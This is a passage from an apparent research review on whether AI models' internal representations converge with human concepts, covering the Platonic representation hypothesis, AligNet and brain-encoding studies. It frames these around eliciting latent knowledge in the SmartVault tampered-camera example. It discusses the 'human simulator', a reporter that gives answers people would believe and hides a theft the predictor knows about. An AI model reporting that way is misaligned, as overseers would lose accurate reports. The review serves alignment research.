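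There is also a mathematical argument for convergence, which relies on an assumption that matters for the vault. It treats the world as a sequence of events and measures how strongly two events a and b go together by

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which is positive when they occur together more often than chance. Some training methods push the inner product of two representations toward this number. If every sensor gives each event its own distinct reading, the numbers are the same for pictures as for text, and networks trained on either should end up with the same similarity matrix. The vault's camera breaks the assumption, because a safe diamond and a well-hidden theft give it the same picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation, and note that touch could convey an object's shape but not its colour.

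### Testing the Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a range of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture they listed the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model, and for its caption the ten nearest captions according to the language model. The score is the average share of items on both lists:

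agreement = average over i of |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k,

where N(i) and N′(i) are the two lists for item i and k is their length, here 10. Better language models agreed more with vision models. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the senior author, Phillip Isola, explains the agreement by calling both models "shadows of the same world". Alexei Efros, who had advised three of the four authors, says in the same article that he thinks they are wrong.

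Part of the trend came from the way researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that many scores are above zero even for unrelated representations, and that the excess grows with the number of dimensions. Deeper models have an advantage too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, repeated the whole search over layers each time, and took as their threshold a score that shuffled data rarely exceed. The corrected score is

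max(0, (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)).

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA, a standard score that compares whole similarity matrices, and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations become more alike in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart the items are.

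*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison changes two things at once, since neighbour lists are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper introduced a global test that ignores distances. The test links each model's items into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. Agreement on the links also tended to rise with ability, but it weakened as the links' lengths had to match more closely. A model may still be readable without agreement on distances, because a linear translation of the kind Lang and Forré describe can exist between spaces whose distances differ greatly.

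A more serious problem is that the agreement may be coarse. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two models can pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model might now pick another car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. When the researchers let the lists of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1% of its size, agreement stayed stable. So the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

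Longer captions did not remove the difference. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, and across a large set of photographs it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between good vision models. However, when the comparison was limited to how models arranged images within single categories, vision and language models reached 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, so they do share some detail.

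Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. Among 21 language models, the correlation between a model's knowledge score and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions but 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. This is good evidence that the trend continues, but they measured agreement with ten neighbours among 1,024 items, the setting Koepke and colleagues consider coarse.

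### Finding the correspondence from structure alone

If two systems arranged their concepts in the same way, it might be possible to match the concepts without any labels, just by aligning the two arrangements. This would be very valuable for ELK, where the labels are the problem. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes several attempts. Schnaus and colleagues matched image categories to words without any paired examples, with up to 100% accuracy on a set of ten categories. An image classifier they built this way was right 51.1% of the time on another ten-category test, where guessing would give 10%. Jha and colleagues translated between the representations of different text models, and the translations had a cosine similarity of up to about 0.92 with the correct vectors.

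In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match representations without pairs on five datasets, including everyday photographs, environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans, but succeeded only on COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. A small number of pairs helped a lot. With 200 pairs of CT scans and reports, their method identified medical findings slightly better than a model trained end to end on scans and reports. This gives some support to the idea that a partly shared structure reduces the number of labels a reporter needs. But someone must still be able to supply those labels, as a radiologist can for a CT scan, and nobody can do that for a theft that fools everyone.

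### Comparing models with people

Two networks can agree with each other without agreeing with people, so researchers have also given models the same similarity tasks as human participants. The largest comparison, by Du and colleagues, used 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments about 1,854 objects. Ramidi and Scharp report that the judgments came from people, the language model ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. Du and colleagues fitted a separate 66-dimensional space to each of the three sets of judgments. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret. For example, one reflected whether an object has to do with animals, and another whether it has a fine-grained pattern. The models' spaces closely resembled the human one.

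Rocks are a harder test, because few people have words for the differences between them. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. They used these ratings to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, rotated and stretched that space to fit the human one, and compared the dimensions one at a time. For GPT-4o the correlation was 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for red–green hue. Hue rose to 0.80 when they gave the model's space ten dimensions, so the ratings did contain information about hue, but it was spread across dimensions. GPT-4o's correlations averaged 0.75 over the eight dimensions, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary image classifier.

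Sanders and colleagues then used each space to predict how people would sort 120 rocks into ten categories. GPT-4o's space accounted for 89.5% of the variation in people's choices, and the space built from human ratings accounted for 83.5%. The human space probably did worse because its data were noisy, with only one or two ratings for most pairs. Adding five more dimensions that people had rated directly raised the figures to 92.8% and 92.1%, removing most of GPT-4o's advantage. The researchers caution that a similarity between the two spaces doesn't explain how a model reaches its judgments.

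In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) collected 35,000 choices from each of 77 open-weight models about the similarity of 128 everyday objects. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of how well a model's choices agreed with people's. Larger models also agreed more (r = 0.45), but size made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for other features, such as layer width. GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests.

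These results are hard to interpret because, for the language models and vision-language models, all three studies relied on answers to prompts, not on activations. Sanders and colleagues used activations only for simpler image networks, such as the ordinary classifier. A model could give human-like answers because its own concepts are human-like, or because it is good at predicting what a person would say, as the human simulator is. Instruction tuning may also make the answers more human-like without changing the concepts, since a model that ignores the question will answer unlike people whatever its concepts are. Consistent with this, Studdiford and colleagues found that models' agreement with people correlated at 0.68 with their scores on a test of instruction-following.

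Simple systems can also produce human-like similarities between objects. In the same study, FastText, a much smaller system that assigns one fixed vector to each word, came notably close to people. A table of word vectors presumably doesn't contain a working model of a vault, so human-like similarities are weak evidence that a system has one.

### Why the overlap exists

Ramidi and Scharp accept that independently trained representations share a structure, but they reject the claim that it is the fundamental structure of reality. They point out that "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in English, and that the corresponding Portuguese words and pictures of dragons show the same pattern. Dragons don't exist, so the pattern can't come from real ones. Ramidi and Scharp explain that people write the texts and take the pictures, so both kinds of data reflect the patterns in human experience.

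This criticism also applies to the natural abstraction hypothesis, or at least to arguments for it from existing models. If two networks learn "dog" from human sentences and human photographs, their agreement is weak evidence that every mind would form the concept. A predictor that learns mostly from human writing may acquire human concepts from its data, but one that learns from voltages, vibration sensors and the vault's control signals would have less human structure to copy, so it would depend more on human-alignment training to acquire those concepts.

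The two explanations can both be true, since human experience has patterns partly because the world does. Separating them would require models trained on data that people did little to shape. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, discussed below, comes closer to this than comparisons of pictures with captions do.

### The dispute over brains

Brain recordings let researchers compare models with people without relying on what people say or what models output. Researchers fit a simple function that predicts the recorded activity from a network's activations, then test it on new stimuli. Networks are the best available predictors of human brain responses to images and language, and in some datasets they predict nearly all the activity that can be predicted given the noise in the recordings. Ramidi and Scharp describe an example in which Goldstein and colleagues used about 90%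 of the words to fit a linear map between the language model GPT-2 and recordings from a language area. The map then predicted the activity for words left out of the fitting.

How closely models and people match depends heavily on the measure. When He and colleagues correlated similarity matrices from two language models with matrices from scalp recordings of people listening to stories, the average correlations were only about 0.09 and 0.06. Scalp recordings are noisy, so the true match could be closer, but these results don't show that it is.

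Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), argue that a model can predict brain activity without doing what the brain does, because different mechanisms can perform the same function. They accept that a model that does what the brain does will predict its activity, but say the reverse doesn't follow. They add that researchers don't apply the inference consistently. A model with superhuman memory clearly does something brains do not, yet nobody concludes that it must fail to predict brain activity. They recommend that researchers start from a mechanism they believe the brain uses, build it into a model, and then test whether the model's activity correlates with the brain's.

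Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues explain in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) how a network can predict brain activity without using the same features as the brain. Texture and shape go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that recognises objects by texture can predict brain activity that responds to shape. They list many ways vision networks differed from people, including errors on images with tiny alterations and trouble judging whether two shapes are the same. They argue for controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time.

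In published replies, de Vries and colleagues accepted many of these failures but expected most to be temporary, since researchers can change a network's training and design. Golan and colleagues argued that networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, so the failure of today's networks does not refute the approach. This is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it does little to help someone who wants to read a model's beliefs. If networks can implement almost any mechanism, a network's success at predicting brain activity does not show which mechanism it uses.

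A better reply comes from experiments that use a model to control brain activity. Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a GPT-based model to choose new sentences that should strongly excite or suppress the brain's language areas, and the sentences had the predicted effects in new participants. Fewer wrong models would pass this test than would fit existing recordings. But the sentences came from a large collection of existing text, so features that usually occur together there may also have occurred together in the chosen sentences.

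Guest and Martin are right that prediction cannot prove a shared mechanism, but it can make one more likely. How much more likely depends on whether the experiment separated the features that a different mechanism might use. The two-variable vault has the same problem, because in ordinary scenes the diamond is present exactly when the camera shows it.

### What this means for the tampered camera

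The studies comparing models with people mostly asked about familiar objects, which are probably the easy cases. Studdiford and colleagues found more agreement on concrete objects and typical members of a category, and less on words with several meanings. Their results about what makes a model human-like were similar when they repeated the study with 213 emotion words. But "tampered with" describes how a picture came about, rather than a kind of object or a feeling.

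A language model will almost certainly place "tampering" close to "sabotage", much as people do, so it can probably use the word correctly in a conversation. But the vault's owner needs a predictor to have an activation that changes when somebody tampers with *this* camera. The closeness of the two words is not evidence that the predictor has such an activation, or that it is easy to find.

If a thief makes the camera replay an old frame, the replayed picture is identical to the original. A vision model that sees only the picture must give both the same activations, with a cosine similarity of 1, and people will agree that the two pictures are the same. Human and model geometries can therefore match perfectly on every picture and contain nothing about the theft. The difference can appear only in the representations of a model that also takes in the actions and the earlier video, as the SmartVault's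 predictor does.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines world models, which are closer to that predictor and learn to forecast how an environment will change. It reports evidence that world models of the same environment converge, within limits set by their architecture. If that holds for richer environments, a translator built for one predictor might take less work to adapt to another. But two predictors could share a concept that no person has. To find out whether they share the human concept of tampering, researchers would have to compare models with informed people on scenes that look the same but have different causes.

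## What happens when networks are trained toward human similarity judgments?

Models and people already have much in common, at least in how they group familiar objects. To find out whether training can make them more alike, researchers have to change a network and compare it with the original. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) distinguish three aims. Most studies that compare models with people *measure* how alike their representations are. Researchers can also *bridge* two systems by mapping their representations into a common space, as Sanders and colleagues did when they rotated and stretched a model's arrangement of rocks to fit the human one. Human-alignment training aims to *increase* alignment, which requires changing at least one of the systems. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that a network with more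 human-like representations does not always perform better or behave more like people.

### How AligNet works

Muttenthaler and colleagues used a method called AligNet to retrain the image classifier that had placed lizards near plants, and the retrained classifier placed them closer to other animals. The main obstacle was a shortage of data, because the millions of odd-one-out choices in THINGS cover only 1,854 objects, with one picture of each. Networks trained directly on these choices overfitted, meaning they learned the particular examples too closely. They nearly always became worse at recognising new kinds of pictures, and even on THINGS they matched human choices less often than AligNet's networks did. AligNet therefore uses the human choices to adjust a single large model, the teacher, which then labels millions of new triplets for training other networks, the students.

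The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a vision model that learned from pictures paired with text. It represents each picture as a vector x of 1,152 numbers. The researchers left the model itself unchanged and fitted a transformation of its output,

x′ = Wx + b,

where W is a matrix and b a vector. The similarity of pictures i and j is then S_ij = x′_i · x′_j. For a triplet of pictures i, j and k, a formula called the softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities:

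P(i and j are the closest pair) = exp(S_ij/τ) / [exp(S_ij/τ) + exp(S_ik/τ) + exp(S_jk/τ)].

This is also the probability that k is the odd one out. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how much a difference in similarity affects the probability. Suppose τ is 1, a cat and a dog have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to a candelabra. The formula then gives a probability of about 79% that the candelabra is the odd one out, and about 11% for each animal.

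A person's choice doesn't show how sure they were, because someone who can barely decide between the knife and the table still has to pick one. To estimate this uncertainty, the researchers used a statistical model that gives each object a range of plausible positions instead of a single point. They drew 50 sets of positions from these ranges, computed the choice probabilities for each set, and averaged them. They then fitted the teacher's transformation, W and b, to these averages, so that it reflected how close each choice was.

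They also added a penalty that keeps W close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which would only rescale the vectors. This protects the fine structure of the original representations. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) had found that fitting human judgments without such protection changed which items lay close together and harmed performance on other tasks.

The researchers then applied the adjusted teacher to ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They sorted them into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representations and drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher labelled each triplet with three probabilities, one for each possible closest pair. Students trained on random triplets did consistently worse, but sampling by ImageNet's own categories worked as well as sampling by clusters.

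Finally, each student learned to reproduce the labels. If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's, training minimises

loss = average over triplets of Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where the sum runs over the three pairs. The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. In the second term, θ stands for the student's parameters and θ₀ for their values before this training. Unlike the regularizer described at the start, this penalty does not draw the network toward human structure. It discourages the student from moving too far from what it has already learned.

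### Closer to people, and to each other

The transformation raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.7%. Human disagreement limits accuracy to 66.67%, according to Muttenthaler and colleagues. The students were trained in very different ways. Some were ordinary image classifiers, two were trained on pictures without labels, one was trained to write captions, and one was a smaller SigLIP. Before AligNet, they matched 35% to 51% of the human choices, compared with 33% for guessing. Afterwards, they all matched 59% to 63%.

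THINGS mostly tests broad distinctions, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a second dataset, Levels, from 473 people. Each triplet has three pictures from different categories, three from the same category, or two from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and the majority choice counted as the human answer. The table gives their figures for how often the five standard-size students chose that answer.

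| Pictures in the triplet | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 61.92% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 60–63% | 65.92% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–90% | 93–94% | 89.21% |

The largest gain was in comparisons between different categories, where the students scored higher than people. The researchers compared each participant's choice with the majority among the other four participants, but compared the students' choices with the majority among all five, so the higher scores do not mean that the students judged similarity better than people do.

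Suppose four people pick the candelabra and one picks the cat. Each of the four agrees with the majority of the others and the fifth does not, so the human figure for this triplet is 80%. A student that picks the candelabra scores 100%. A student can therefore beat the human figure by always giving the most typical answer, which no individual does. The AligNet students' score shows that they are closer to average opinion than a typical participant is. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large general-purpose model from 2025, gave the majority answer on 61.3% of these triplets when prompted to choose.

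The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. The researchers used response time as a measure of human uncertainty, since people took longer over triplets on which they disagreed. They measured a student's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the three pairs. On triplets from three different categories, the correlation between these measures was at most 0.18 before AligNet and about 0.5 afterwards. This is useful when a model should be uncertain about the same things as people. But people are not uncertain when they see a convincing fake, so matching their uncertainty would not help detect a well-hidden theft.

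Training shifted the networks' representations of pictures in line with the human hierarchy of categories. The representations of two dogs moved closer together, those of a dog and a bird moved somewhat closer, and those of a dog and a guitar moved apart. The changes grew from the early layers to the late ones, as expected when the loss applies only to the final representation.

Networks that had arranged pictures very differently before training arranged them much more similarly afterwards. This happened even without a common teacher to imitate. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment in which each network got its own linear transformation, fitted directly to the THINGS choices. The correlations between different networks' similarity matrices were typically 0.2 to 0.5 before the transformation and much higher afterwards. Whether the shared geometry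 is the right one depends on how much information similarity judgments contain.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) supports the finding with a different measure. It compares nine AligNet models with their original versions, using a score for how much a model's representations recur in other vision models. The score rose in eight of the nine, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average.

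### What the human choices contributed

AligNet students also became better at ordinary tasks. To test how quickly they could learn new categories, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear probe on its representations with one labelled picture per category. They did this for four models on ten datasets, including birds, flowers, pets and types of scene. The probe did better after AligNet in 32 of the 40 comparisons, and the accuracy of one student, DINOv2, rose 2.7-fold on a dataset of pets. This resembles the reporter's situation, because the probe has to learn to read something from a fixed network with very few labels.

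All the students also improved on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong but people find easier. The gains were as large as 9.5 percentage points. Every student also improved on tests in which a probe is trained on some kinds of an object, such as Dalmatians, and tested on others, such as poodles. A few results were worse. For example, SigLIP students became slightly worse at recognising blurred or noisy pictures.

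These gains could have come from the human judgments or from the students' learning from a strong teacher. To separate the two, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure without fitting the teacher to people's choices. The table gives the students' accuracy on THINGS.

| Student | Original | Teacher without human choices | Teacher with human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard image classifier | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
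| Captioning model (CapPa) | 40.6% | 47.0% | 62.1% |
| Label-free model (DINOv2) | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| Small SigLIP | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

The human choices clearly mattered for similarity, but they mattered much less for learning from one example, where students of the unadjusted teacher gained nearly as much. The version with human choices was still better in 80 of 110 comparisons, and the average difference was statistically significant. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the teacher and to the way they trained the students. Some students did better than their teacher on the tests with new kinds of objects, and the researchers take this as a hint that human judgments played a larger part there.

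Learning human similarity structure also did not replace other training. A network trained only on AligNet's triplets, starting from random parameters, arranged objects in a human-like way and came close to the other students on THINGS, but it lacked much of the knowledge they had gained from earlier training. With one labelled picture per category, it recognised only about 27% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 56% for a SigLIP student of the same size.

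A further experiment compared two versions of the standard classifier, one taught with human choices and one without. The researchers selected the 200 pairs of pictures whose similarity differed most between the versions. Both pictures in a pair came from the same category, and a typical pair was two red pandas or two tape players that differed in colour or style. The researchers then asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures in each pair were in content, ignoring superficial visual features. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the similarities in the version taught with human choices, and of −0.12 with those in the other.

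So training on human choices led the network to give less weight to superficial detail. This helps with red pandas, but such a detail might be the only visible sign that a camera has been tampered with. The trained network could therefore represent the genuine and tampered pictures as more similar than before.

The benefit also seemed to depend on what the human data covered. On separate similarity ratings within single categories, AligNet brought the student models closer to human judgments for animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruits, vegetables or furniture. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles. If so, judgments about everyday objects would do little for concepts such as tampering, unless people also judged examples of it.

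Larger networks gained more from the training. With ten labelled pictures per category, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points for a classifier with 22 million parameters, 6.3 points for one with 87 million, and 8.3 points for one with 305 million. This is encouraging, given the worry that translation becomes harder as the predictor grows. But the three classifiers are sizes of a single design, and all are very small compared with the systems that the worry concerns.

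### Why agreement should save labels

Sucholutsky and Griffiths derived the U-shaped relationship between human alignment and learning from few examples from a simple model of teaching. A teacher sees a new object and tells a student where it belongs by sending messages such as "it is closer to the tiger than to the horse". Each message carries one bit of information, which the student uses to rule out part of its own representation space. Their summary, *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, explains that the label "tiger" amounts to a set of such messages, each stating that the picture is closer to tigers than to something else.

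If the teacher and the student arrange objects differently, some messages will be false in the student's space. Let ε be the probability that the two disagree about a message. The student is then in the position of someone listening on a noisy line that flips each bit with probability ε. The information that gets through per message is

1 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε),

and the number of messages required grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − H(ε)). If they disagree about 10% of messages, the student needs about 1.9 times as many as with perfect agreement. At 25% it needs 5.3 times as many, and at 40% about 34 times. At 50% the messages carry no information at all. Beyond that point the number falls again, since a student that disagrees about 90% of messages can simply reverse every one of them.

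To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths used 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They gave each model 1 to 80 labelled pictures of each new category, and corrected for how well the models did on ImageNet. The most human-like models learned well from few examples, and were also more robust to misleading photographs and to changes of style, such as sketches of familiar objects.

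The 491 models in this comparison had not been trained to resemble people, and they differed in many other ways that could have made some of them better learners. AligNet is a more direct test because it changes a given network. The more human-like version usually learns faster, but its advantage is modest over a version trained with the same teacher without human choices. Human-like structure by itself may therefore have a smaller effect than the comparison across models suggests.

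The theory also assumes that disagreements are spread randomly across messages, but in the vault they might all concern the same few scenes. Suppose a predictor agrees with well-informed people about 99% of comparisons, and the remaining 1% all involve a tampered camera. The formula implies that a learner would need only about 9% more messages than with perfect agreement. That may be true for an average fact about the vault, but the owner wants to know about the tampering, and every message about that would be wrong.

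### Learning what people value

A robot that loses a point for stealing candy should conclude that other kinds of theft are bad without trying them. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether human-like representations make such inferences easier. They wrote descriptions of 50 morally significant actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. Some people rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100, and others judged how similar the actions were.

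The learner was a simple program that predicted the value of an action from the ratings of similar actions. It took its similarities from a language model and could not change them. The researchers obtained similarity matrices from 16 models that turn text into vectors, and from four versions of GPT, which they prompted to rate how related two actions were. This let them compare learners that differed only in their matrix. A matrix counted as more human-like if it correlated more strongly with the human matrix.

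The task was a multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward for the option it picks. In the first phase, the program could use only 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from ten drawn at random and received the human rating of its choice with a little noise added. It had to balance picking actions that looked good against trying ones it was unsure of. Actions rated below 50 counted as bad. In the second phase, the program had to choose among the other 25 actions without further learning.

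Wynn and colleagues ran the experiment 100 times for each model. With a more human-like matrix, the program earned more reward and took fewer bad actions, both while learning and when it faced new actions. They then replaced morality with other qualities, such as honesty and fairness, testing ten in all. The pattern held for every quality except an action's difficulty, where a more human-like matrix made no significant difference on new actions. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on who is doing the task. In a control experiment, they rewarded the program for the number of characters in a description. Human similarities were not the best guide to this, so their advantage was specific to things that people judge.

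Their mathematical analysis is helpful for thinking about reporters. Let y be the ratings of the actions that the program has tried, K the matrix of similarities among those actions, and K* the matrix of similarities between them and the new ones. The program's prediction for the new actions is

predicted ratings = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y.

Errors in K* do more damage than equally large errors in K, and the experiments with language models were consistent with this. For a reporter, y would be the labels that people can supply, K the similarities among the scenes they understand, and K* the similarities between those scenes and the ones that would fool them. Matching human judgments about ordinary scenes improves K. But a hidden theft is a new scene, so the reporter's answer depends on whether the predictor represents it as similar to a visible theft or to a safe diamond. People who judged only the pictures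 would group it with the safe diamond.

The experiment is limited evidence about networks. The program used fixed similarities, so no network was trained to be more human-like. Models with human-like similarities may also have been better in other ways. The 50 actions came from one category of a single dataset, and the raters were English speakers in the United States. In preliminary simulations, the link was nearly guaranteed because the researchers computed the similarities from the moral scores that the program had to learn.

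In their summary of this line of work, Sucholutsky and Griffiths nevertheless call human-like representations a prerequisite for learning human values. Wynn and colleagues describe them as helpful but not sufficient, and their simulations support this weaker claim. A standard bandit method that ignored similarities did better than a program with a badly mismatched similarity matrix. A learner that can try every action therefore does not need human-like similarities, although it does need them, or some other guide, to judge actions that nobody has rated.

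### Follow-ups from 2026

Researchers later tested whether training a network to match human judgments also makes it more similar to the human brain. On average, nine AligNet models predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, slightly better than their original versions did, with a correlation of 0.404 compared with 0.352. This suggests that the training captures something about how people process pictures, and not only how they answer one kind of question.

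Training on similarity judgments can also make a model worse at predicting brain activity. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) starts from models that predict the activity of small volumes of a person's brain from the picture the person sees. Training them further on similarity judgments increased their agreement with those judgments by an average of 190% when the judgments came from the same person and 119% when they came from many people. Their accuracy at predicting brain activity fell by 9.2% and 7.1% respectively, with large differences between participants. These models had already been fitted to brain recordings, which may explain why they got worse while the AligNet models improved. Different kinds of human data do not all point to a single human structure, so a designer who wants human-like representations has to decide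 whether to match people's judgments or their brain activity, and which people to match.

Networks can also acquire human-like similarities without any human similarity judgments, which is more awkward for the proposal. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks to sort pictures into a few very broad classes derived from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. A network trained on eight classes agreed more closely with the THINGS similarities than one trained on 1,000 classes, and more closely than every pretrained model in the comparison.

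This makes human-like geometry easy to obtain but also less informative. A network that only had to tell eight kinds of thing apart almost certainly hasn't learned most human concepts about them, so much of the agreement on THINGS must come from a few broad distinctions, such as whether something is alive. A network could therefore score high without representing any of the finer distinctions an owner might ask about, such as the difference between a diamond and a good replica.

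On the other hand, broad distinctions may be what people need to make sense of a network. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six vision models on how well people can interpret them. None of its three measures of interpretability was significantly related to performance on standard tasks, but interpretability was strongly related to agreement with people's coarse similarity judgments. Six models are too few to rule out other explanations, and the study did not test whether changing a model's agreement with people would change its interpretability. Still, the result is closer to what the proposal requires than a gain in classification, because it concerns whether people can understand what is inside a network.

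All these experiments used vision models. Muttenthaler and colleagues expect language models to have a similar weakness, since training to predict the next word mainly teaches a model to tell likely words apart and teaches it little about how they relate to unlikely ones. They suggest that a version of their method could help. They also caution that human representations may vary between individuals and cultures, that human judgment has flaws a technical system should not always copy, and that AligNet ignores context, although people may group the same three objects differently on different occasions. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses this last problem.

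### Answers that people could check

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AligNet as a step towards more trustworthy AI systems. The experiments measured whether networks agree with people about similarity, classify pictures correctly, and transfer their learning to new categories and conditions. In the classification tests, a person could check the answer by looking at the picture, since even a poodle the network has never seen is visibly a dog. In terms of the two-variable vault, D and C had the same value in every test, so a probe that tracked appearances would have scored as well as one that tracked the facts.

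The value-learning experiment is less like the vault case, because the correct answer was by definition what people thought, so a program only had to learn to predict human opinion. If human-like representations make human opinion easier to learn, they may help the human simulator at least as much as the direct translator.

None of these experiments gave a network information that its human judges lacked and then tried to read that information from its activations. A network could therefore improve on every measure used here while its record of a hidden theft stayed as hard to find or became harder.

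## Does matching human similarity geometry fix what a network computes?

Matching human similarity geometry does not generally fix what a network computes. Two networks can have the same geometry and compute different things, or compute the same thing with very different geometries. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved this in *Not all solutions are created equal* for a network simple enough to analyse completely.

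### One function, many geometries

The network has two layers of weights and nothing nonlinear between them. A matrix W₁ turns the input x into a hidden representation h, and a matrix W₂ turns h into the output:

h = W₁x, output = W₂h = W₂W₁x.

If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the output becomes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x. This equals W₂W₁x, so every input still gives the same output as before. But the hidden representation changes from h to Qh. If the columns of H are the hidden representations of all the inputs, the matrix of their inner products changes from HᵀH to HᵀQᵀQH. These similarities stay the same if Q only rotates or reflects the space, but they generally change if Q stretches some directions and shrinks others.

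The hidden layer can also carry information that the output does not need, as long as W₂ ignores it or cancels it out. Together these two freedoms allow almost any geometry. Braun and colleagues showed this with a network that links items to their places in a tree of categories. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, outline an elephant. The similarity matrix is highly structured, but its structure comes from the elephant and has nothing to do with the tree.

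It is even easier to build two networks with one geometry and different functions. They can share W₁ and differ in W₂.

Braun and colleagues tested how this affects common methods of comparison by moving networks at random among the solutions to a task. The correlation between two networks' similarity matrices could fluctuate unpredictably, even when both computed the same function. How well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on the type of solution each had reached, and much less on whether they computed the same function. A linear decoder trained at the start of the walk soon stopped working, although the network's output had not changed. A reporter that reads a predictor through a fixed probe could fail in the same way. If further training moved the predictor to another solution, nobody could tell from its forecasts that the probe no longer worked.

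The change from W₁ to QW₁ closely resembles the transformation that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to AligNet's teacher. The transformation's matrix W was probably invertible, because their penalty kept it close to a multiple of the identity. If so, a later layer could undo it and recover every earlier answer. The teacher therefore matched human choices better without any new computation about the pictures. This argument doesn't cover the students, because training adjusted their own parameters.

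### The vault in similarity terms

In the two-variable vault, D is 1 if the diamond is present and C is 1 if the camera shows it. Suppose a network encodes each situation as the pair (0.1D, C). The table gives the inner products between the four situations.

| | Safe, in view | Gone, camera fooled | Safe, camera failed | Gone, in plain sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe, in view** | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
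| **Gone, camera fooled** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| **Safe, camera failed** | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Gone, in plain sight** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A readout that multiplies the first number in each representation by 10 and ignores the second recovers D exactly in all four situations, even though the safe diamond and the fooled camera look almost identical in the table. The safe diamond has a similarity of 1.00 with the fooled camera and 1.01 with itself, and the cosine similarity of the two situations is 0.995.

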